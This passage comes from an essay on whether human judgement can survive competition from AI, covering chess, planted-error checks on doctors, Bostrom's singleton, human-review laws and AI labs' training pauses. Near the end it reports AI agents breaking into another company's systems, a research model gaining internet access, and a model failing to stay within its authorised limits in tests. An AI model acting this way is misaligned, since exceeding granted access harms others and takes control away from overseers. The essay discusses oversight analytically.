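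Canvassers might do better in person or with people who already know them. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Further experiments suggest that the AI's advantage came largely from speed. Researchers measured how far a conversation changed people's political opinions, and AI beat elite debaters, some of them world champions, even after the debaters had been coached. Its lead over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace of about 50 words every minute and a half. A merged canvasser who composed her own sentences would give up much of the AI's advantage, so her employer would probably prefer her to let the AI part write.

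### Advice and company

Donors also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. This suggests that people don't always find machines cold, at least when they don't know they are talking to one.

What people use is different evidence from what they say they prefer. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week. Some of them confide in a chatbot although they say they would rather see a therapist. These may be consistent, since therapists are rarely available at two in the morning and may cost more than these people can afford. Learning which they prefer would require offering them both at the same price and the same hour.

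But competition works through actual prices, so the therapist loses the client either way. She is most likely to keep clients who want something the chatbot can't supply, such as the company of someone who has known them for ten years.

### Why people still watch people play chess

Chess is the best evidence that demand for human thought can continue after machines outperform people. An ordinary phone can run a program that would beat the world champion. Anyone can watch stronger programs play each other online for free, but most fans would rather watch people.

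Chess fans lose nothing they wanted when they watch humans instead of stronger computers, because they have no practical need for the best moves. A patient who chooses a worse doctor, by contrast, may die. Fans want to see a contest, which is more interesting between rivals with similar limits. Computers have also improved the broadcasts. A bar beside the board shows who is winning, so a beginner can see that the champion has just blundered and wait to find out whether her opponent notices. This is suspenseful only if neither player can see the bar.

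This demand supports few jobs, since one broadcast can serve millions of people. It also depends on excluding AI during play. Officials search players and ban phones, and in 2019 they caught a grandmaster using one in the toilet at a tournament in Strasbourg. A strong player needs very little help, perhaps only a signal once or twice in a game that the position contains a winning move.

Fans insist on unaided thought only while they are watching, which is also when officials can supervise the players. They accept that top players prepare at home with engines and memorise the engines' top moves.

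### What the buyer can't see

People who buy an investment report or a condolence letter have no officials to search the writer, so they have to guess how much of the work came from a person, and people guess badly. In *Creative destruction*, buyers put the chance that a game was human-designed at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human designers' games. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell 24 human-made pictures from 26 AI-made ones. The median score was 60%, while random guessing would give 50%.

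Suppose a buyer would pay $100 extra for a report that a person had thought through. She can recognise both human and AI reports 60% of the time, and pays extra only for those that look human to her. Like the credit that readers give for essays, the extra worth paying shrinks as AI writes more of the reports:

| Reports by AI | Chance that a human-looking report is human | Most she should pay extra |
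|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | $60 |
| 80% | 27% | $27 |
| 95% | 7% | $7 |

An analyst whose thinking costs her $30 per report can recover that cost in the first row but not in the others. In those rows, she may stop thinking even though her customers would have paid her three times the cost.

Buyers may be particularly bad at judging whether a person made the things they most want to buy. Among the 9,152 people who judged their favourite picture in the test, a given picture was 22 percentage points more likely to be judged human-made when it was the respondent's favourite. The difference was about the same for AI-made and human-made pictures. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and in every group at least a third of people had an AI-made favourite that they thought was human-made. People may like a picture because they think a person made it, or they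 may think a person made it because they like it. In either case, buyers in an unlabelled market can end up paying the premium for human work when they buy AI-made work.

### What a check could prove

A provenance record is a log of how something was made, which software can sign so that later changes can be detected. For a merged analyst, it could list everything her AI system proposed and everything she altered. It would prove what passed between her and that system, but it wouldn't show whether she had also used a second system on another device, or whether she had considered a paragraph for ten minutes or just left it open on the screen. With an implant, she might not know herself whether an idea had started in her brain.

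Testing an analyst under supervision gives stronger evidence, but about less of her work. An examiner who takes away her devices can establish that she is able to analyse a company alone, but not that she does so in her everyday work. If she has an implant, a room that blocks radio signals would cut its connection but wouldn't stop a program running on the implant itself. If the examiner switches the implant off, he is testing a different mind from the one her clients normally hire.

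Planted errors come closer to measuring what a doctor does at work. Airport security systems already insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to test whether staff notice them. A clinic could similarly add ten old scans with known outcomes to a doctor's monthly workload, each with a wrong AI reading. Suppose a careful doctor catches 80% of these errors, one who checks only half her cases catches 40%, and one who always defers to the AI catches none. If passing requires catching at least seven of the ten, the first doctor passes 88% of the time, the second 5%, and the third never.

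This test can show whether a doctor spent the month checking the AI's work carefully or deferring to it. She could still cheat by asking a second AI to check the first. Passing also doesn't mean that she improves anyone's treatment. If the AI makes one real mistake in 10,000 scans and she reads 1,000 a month, she may catch every planted error and go most of a year without seeing a real one.

Checking that a human did the work costs money, and somebody has to think the human premium justifies that cost. A collector might pay for a film of the painter at work, but the buyers who offered no more for a human-designed game are unlikely to pay for an inspector.

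### The thinking or the presence

There is little evidence that demand for ordinary creative products, such as games and magazine stories, will protect even a human presence once AI does the work equally well. Demand is more likely to protect a human presence in the making of symbolic and one-off goods, but buyers of these goods mostly pay for a story about the maker. Their demand protects the maker's thinking only if the story is about her thinking and somebody checks that it is true.

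Demand best protects human thinking where the thinking is itself the performance, as in chess and perhaps live debate or improvised music. However, few people could earn a living this way, and they would have to work without their AI parts.

Care work could employ far more people, and it requires a working human brain even if an AI system chooses the treatment. A nurse who spent the visit reading out an AI's sentences would soon seem odd to a patient who knew her, though she could hide this for longer with a discreet earpiece and some acting skill.

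The public may insist for a long time that people make the decisions in courts and hospitals, because many people think it wrong for a machine to decide. But defendants and patients can see only that the judge is human or that a doctor signed the form. They cannot inspect the records, or plant errors in the AI's output to test whether the judge or doctor catches them. If a court or clinic saves money by letting its staff defer to the AI, the people it serves may still get a human judge or doctor who no longer uses her own judgement.

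## Whether rules can protect slower minds

A government might be able to make doctors use their own judgement, even though patients can't tell whether they do. Bostrom's 2004 essay considered remedies of this kind for a world of uploads. A government could ban minds from outsourcing their thinking. It could also tax the ones that did and subsidise the kinds of mind we value, until outsourcing no longer paid. He thought only a singleton could sustain these policies, because a region that restricted its own minds would be outcompeted by regions that didn't.

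### A tax in one region

The tax could be moderate. In the earlier growth example, the wealth of people who kept control of their decisions grew by 5% a year, while that of people who deferred grew by 10%. Suppose the two groups are equally rich, and a government takes a quarter of the deferrers' gains and gives the money to the others. Both groups' wealth then grows by 7.5% a year, so they stay equally rich.

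If an equally rich region next door consists entirely of deferrers who pay no such tax, then after a century the taxed region has 9% of the two regions' combined wealth. The tax still helps the people who kept control, who are about ten times richer than they would have been without it. But this assumes that the deferrers in the taxed region stay to pay it. Their AI systems can run in any country with a data centre, so many of these deferrers would probably move.

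Bostrom's claim also assumes that restraint slows growth, but many restraints only lower output by a fixed share. Germans work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans, and Germany has stayed rich. If a rule cuts a region's output by 20% but lets it grow as fast as an otherwise equal neighbour, the region keeps 44% of their combined output for as long as the rule lasts. A law requiring a person to approve every dismissal would probably have this kind of effect. A law requiring people to take part in every step of scientific research could slow growth itself, and the neighbour's lead would then compound.

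Distance can protect a slower region for a long time. In the 1630s Japan's rulers banned nearly all foreign travel and most foreign trade, and kept the bans for more than 200 years. American steam warships arrived in 1853, and the government that had kept the country closed fell within fifteen years.

### Agreements without a world government

Some international restraints have lasted without a world authority to enforce them. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has since joined the agreement. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. Manufacturers had substitutes, so they had little to gain from cheating. Air samples also reveal cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC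 were rising again, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

The 1972 treaty against biological weapons did much worse. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments grasped its size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

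These cases suggest that a restraint can last without a singleton if others can detect violations, if violators gain little, and if rivals accept the same rule. Deferral to AI is hard to detect, because a doctor who has stopped thinking for herself leaves no physical trace that anyone can test for. The gain from deferring and the number of rivals who would have to agree both vary greatly between fields.

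### What a singleton would risk

A world authority could bind every rival, but it would have as much trouble as anyone else detecting when people defer to AI. To enforce a ban, its inspectors would have to search people's devices and perhaps the records of their implants, and they would need AI to read so much material. Officials who deferred to that AI would get through more cases and win more promotions, so the competition that the authority had stopped between countries could continue among its own staff.

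A world authority's mistakes would also be harder to notice. After the king of Portugal turned him down, Columbus could ask the Spanish court, and Portugal soon learned what it had missed. If a world authority banned deferral in medicine and patients died as a result, there would be no country without the ban to compare against.

Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could be a democratic world government. But it might stop needing its citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear ordinary states will, and people who disliked it would have nowhere else to go. It might therefore protect human judgement only as long as its rulers wanted to, and nobody could do much if they changed their minds.

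### Caught one time in a hundred

Sports officials have long had to enforce a rule against doping that many athletes would like to break. Rolf Ulrich, Harrison Pope and colleagues surveyed athletes at the 2011 athletics world championships in South Korea. Each athlete thought of a birthday, which determined whether they answered a harmless question or one about whether they had doped in the past year. Nobody could tell which question an athlete had answered, but the researchers knew how often each should come up, so they could estimate that 43.6% of the athletes had doped. Only 0.5% of the drug tests at the championships were positive.

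The two figures measure different things, because a test may detect a drug for only days or weeks after an athlete takes it. Athletes who rushed through the instructions may also have inflated the estimate. But even if the true figure were a quarter of the estimate, testing at the event would have caught fewer than one doper in twenty.

If a single test catches a doper 1% of the time, ten tests a year catch her about 10% of the time. The threat of a ban then deters her only if she would lose more than about nine times what she gains by doping. A champion might lose that much, but an athlete who would have no career without the drug has little to lose. Testing still limits the advantage of cheating, even though it doesn't stop it, because large doses are easier to detect and so athletes take less.

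Chess rules on computer help depend on what officials can check. Officials ban chess engines in tournament halls, where they can search the players. The correspondence federation allows engines because nobody can check what players use at home during games that last months. Online sites compare players' moves with an engine's choices and close suspicious accounts. This works well against a beginner who suddenly plays like a machine, but poorly against a grandmaster who takes one hint a game. An implant that ran a chess program would make the tournament ban much harder to enforce, because a search would be less likely to find it.

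Sporting bodies also have an advantage over most regulators because they control the prize. A chess player can become world champion only under the federation's rules, but a client who finds her lawyer too slow can hire another one.

### Laws that require a person

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and where another law allows it. An employer could try to avoid the article by having somebody sign each decision, but courts have not always accepted this. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of its app, and found that human involvement was little more than symbolic. In the same year the EU's highest court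 ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. However, the Uber drivers had to sue to get their ruling, and most people who lose out because of an automated decision never sue.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts the duty to enable human oversight mainly on the companies that build high-risk systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Once the article applies, it will ensure that overseers can overrule the AI, but whether they have the time or any reason to do so will depend on their employers.

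California has gone further for decisions to dismiss or discipline workers. Its No Robo Bosses Act bars employers from relying solely on AI to make them. An employer that relies "primarily" on AI must have a person corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files and peer reviews, and must tell the worker in writing, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which summarises reports by CNBC and the Guardian. Merely approving the AI's decision isn't enough, as TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025 and signed this one on 30 September 2026. It takes effect in July 2027.

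Such a rule works well for dismissals. A worker who has just lost her job has good reason to complain, and she learns from the written notice that she can. An hour of a manager's time costs little compared with a year's salary, and competitors in the state must spend the same hour. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that state and local officials can enforce the law, but that lawmakers dropped protections for gig workers, the group that had to go to court in Amsterdam.

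Another California law in the same package deals with the quality of the work. It stops hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports. This comes closer to protecting the brain's contribution, but it would be hard to enforce without something like planted errors. The package also bans employers from collecting data on the electrical signals of a worker's brain or nerves. If that ban holds, an employer couldn't use a worker's implant to find out how much of the work she did herself. This would protect her privacy but make it harder to detect when she defers to the AI.

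### Who changes the decision?

People who review a program's decisions often change very few of them. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That could mean the program was usually right, or that the staff were too busy to check its results. A clearer example comes from the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors, with the help of software, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to review a medical file, though Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

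A child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better results. Its staff use a computer's risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and for a time a fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. The staff had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. The Cigna doctors spent only about a second on each case, so they could hardly have had any information of their own.

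California is therefore right to require other evidence, but "corroborate" is an unfortunate word for it, because a manager who has to corroborate a dismissal will look for reasons to support it. Suppose an AI system wrongly picks out 100 good workers, and the files of 60 of them contain at least one complaint. A manager who stops when she finds support will confirm 60 of the mistakes, even though she checked each file. She would catch more if she had to write her own assessment of each worker before she saw the AI's. That would take longer, so employers who already object to the hour would object more.

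### All night in Geneva

In November 2026, parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A group of seven countries wanted to finish one within a year. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the plan.

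The attempt to get a negotiating mandate failed on 21 November after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report, attributes the failure to Russian objections and adds that the convention's members have made no new law on weapons for 30 years. Their 1995 ban on blinding lasers was comparatively easy to agree on because few armies had come to depend on such weapons.

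The members agreed to give a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts have a task they lacked before, but the countries that would lose most from a strong treaty can still block one in 2028.

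Willing states could make a treaty among themselves, as they did with landmines in 1997. Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty, but it greatly reduced the use of mines elsewhere. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. They had accepted the ban for years although Russia hadn't, and gave it up when they thought an attack had become more likely.

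A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to check than a ban on mines, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that a pilot controls. The gain from breaking the ban may also be large, at least where jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone. The Red Cross proposes to ban only weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, so armies would give up less than under a full ban. A warship could probably keep the automatic gun that shoots down missiles, where seconds matter most, while a person would still decide whether to fire at other people.

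### Companies that slow down alone

AI companies face Bostrom's problem more directly than most countries do, because a rival can overtake them within months. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

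Yet companies did slow down later that year. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding off on its largest planned run. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI writes that tightening security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

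These pauses are weak evidence that a company will hold back for the sake of others. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and another incident could have driven away customers or led to lawsuits, so pausing may have been in OpenAI's commercial interest. The September pause was also short, with training resuming on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Later that month, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a separate review and had not verified the company's fixes.

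Six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that makes each responsible for the safety of its own AI. The accord is voluntary, though officially described as "morally binding". Amodei, whose company signed it, welcomes such initiatives but argues that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

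On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. This is a better example of restraint than OpenAI's pauses, but outsiders can't confirm it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay to investors in October. Smaller research runs also continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

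The delay would hurt Anthropic more if it were behind. The critic Dave Karpf had pointed out in September, after Amodei's first call for a slower pace, that Anthropic was winning the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all. His suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown that applies to everyone preserves the leader's position. But Amodei wrote in October that holding back Anthropic's Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

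### Rules for rivals

Amodei now wants Congress to make restraint compulsory. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, which would make breaches easier to detect. Authorities could block the training or use of a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards. The law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so he also wants to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. This would slow Chinese companies and give American companies a lead, and therefore time to take precautions. The plan fails if the precautions delay American companies by more than that lead.

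Another advantage of a law over a deal between companies is that a court might treat rivals who agreed to slow down together as a cartel. OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose a limit on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may be. The limit could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI suggests measuring this with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Until laboratories agree on a method, a company could exceed the limit and dispute the measurement.

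Of the proposals, a waiting period would help slow minds most directly. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after it trains a new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The table shows how many models a company could build in a year if each model helps to build the next and work on the next can't begin until the wait is over.

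| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

With a 90-day wait, even an infinitely fast AI could produce only about four models a year. A laboratory that removed its last researchers would be only slightly faster than one that kept them. The table exaggerates the effect, because older models could continue the research during the wait and because Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its own rule. The company also decides which work counts as safety.

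Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, with a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. The same fear led Bostrom to the singleton. The waiting period has a better chance of surviving competition because it holds developers back less, and a regulator could check compliance if developers had to log every use of a new model. But it doesn't make people use the time to think. A laboratory could have its AI write the safety assessment on the first day, get a researcher to sign it, and wait out the other 89 days.
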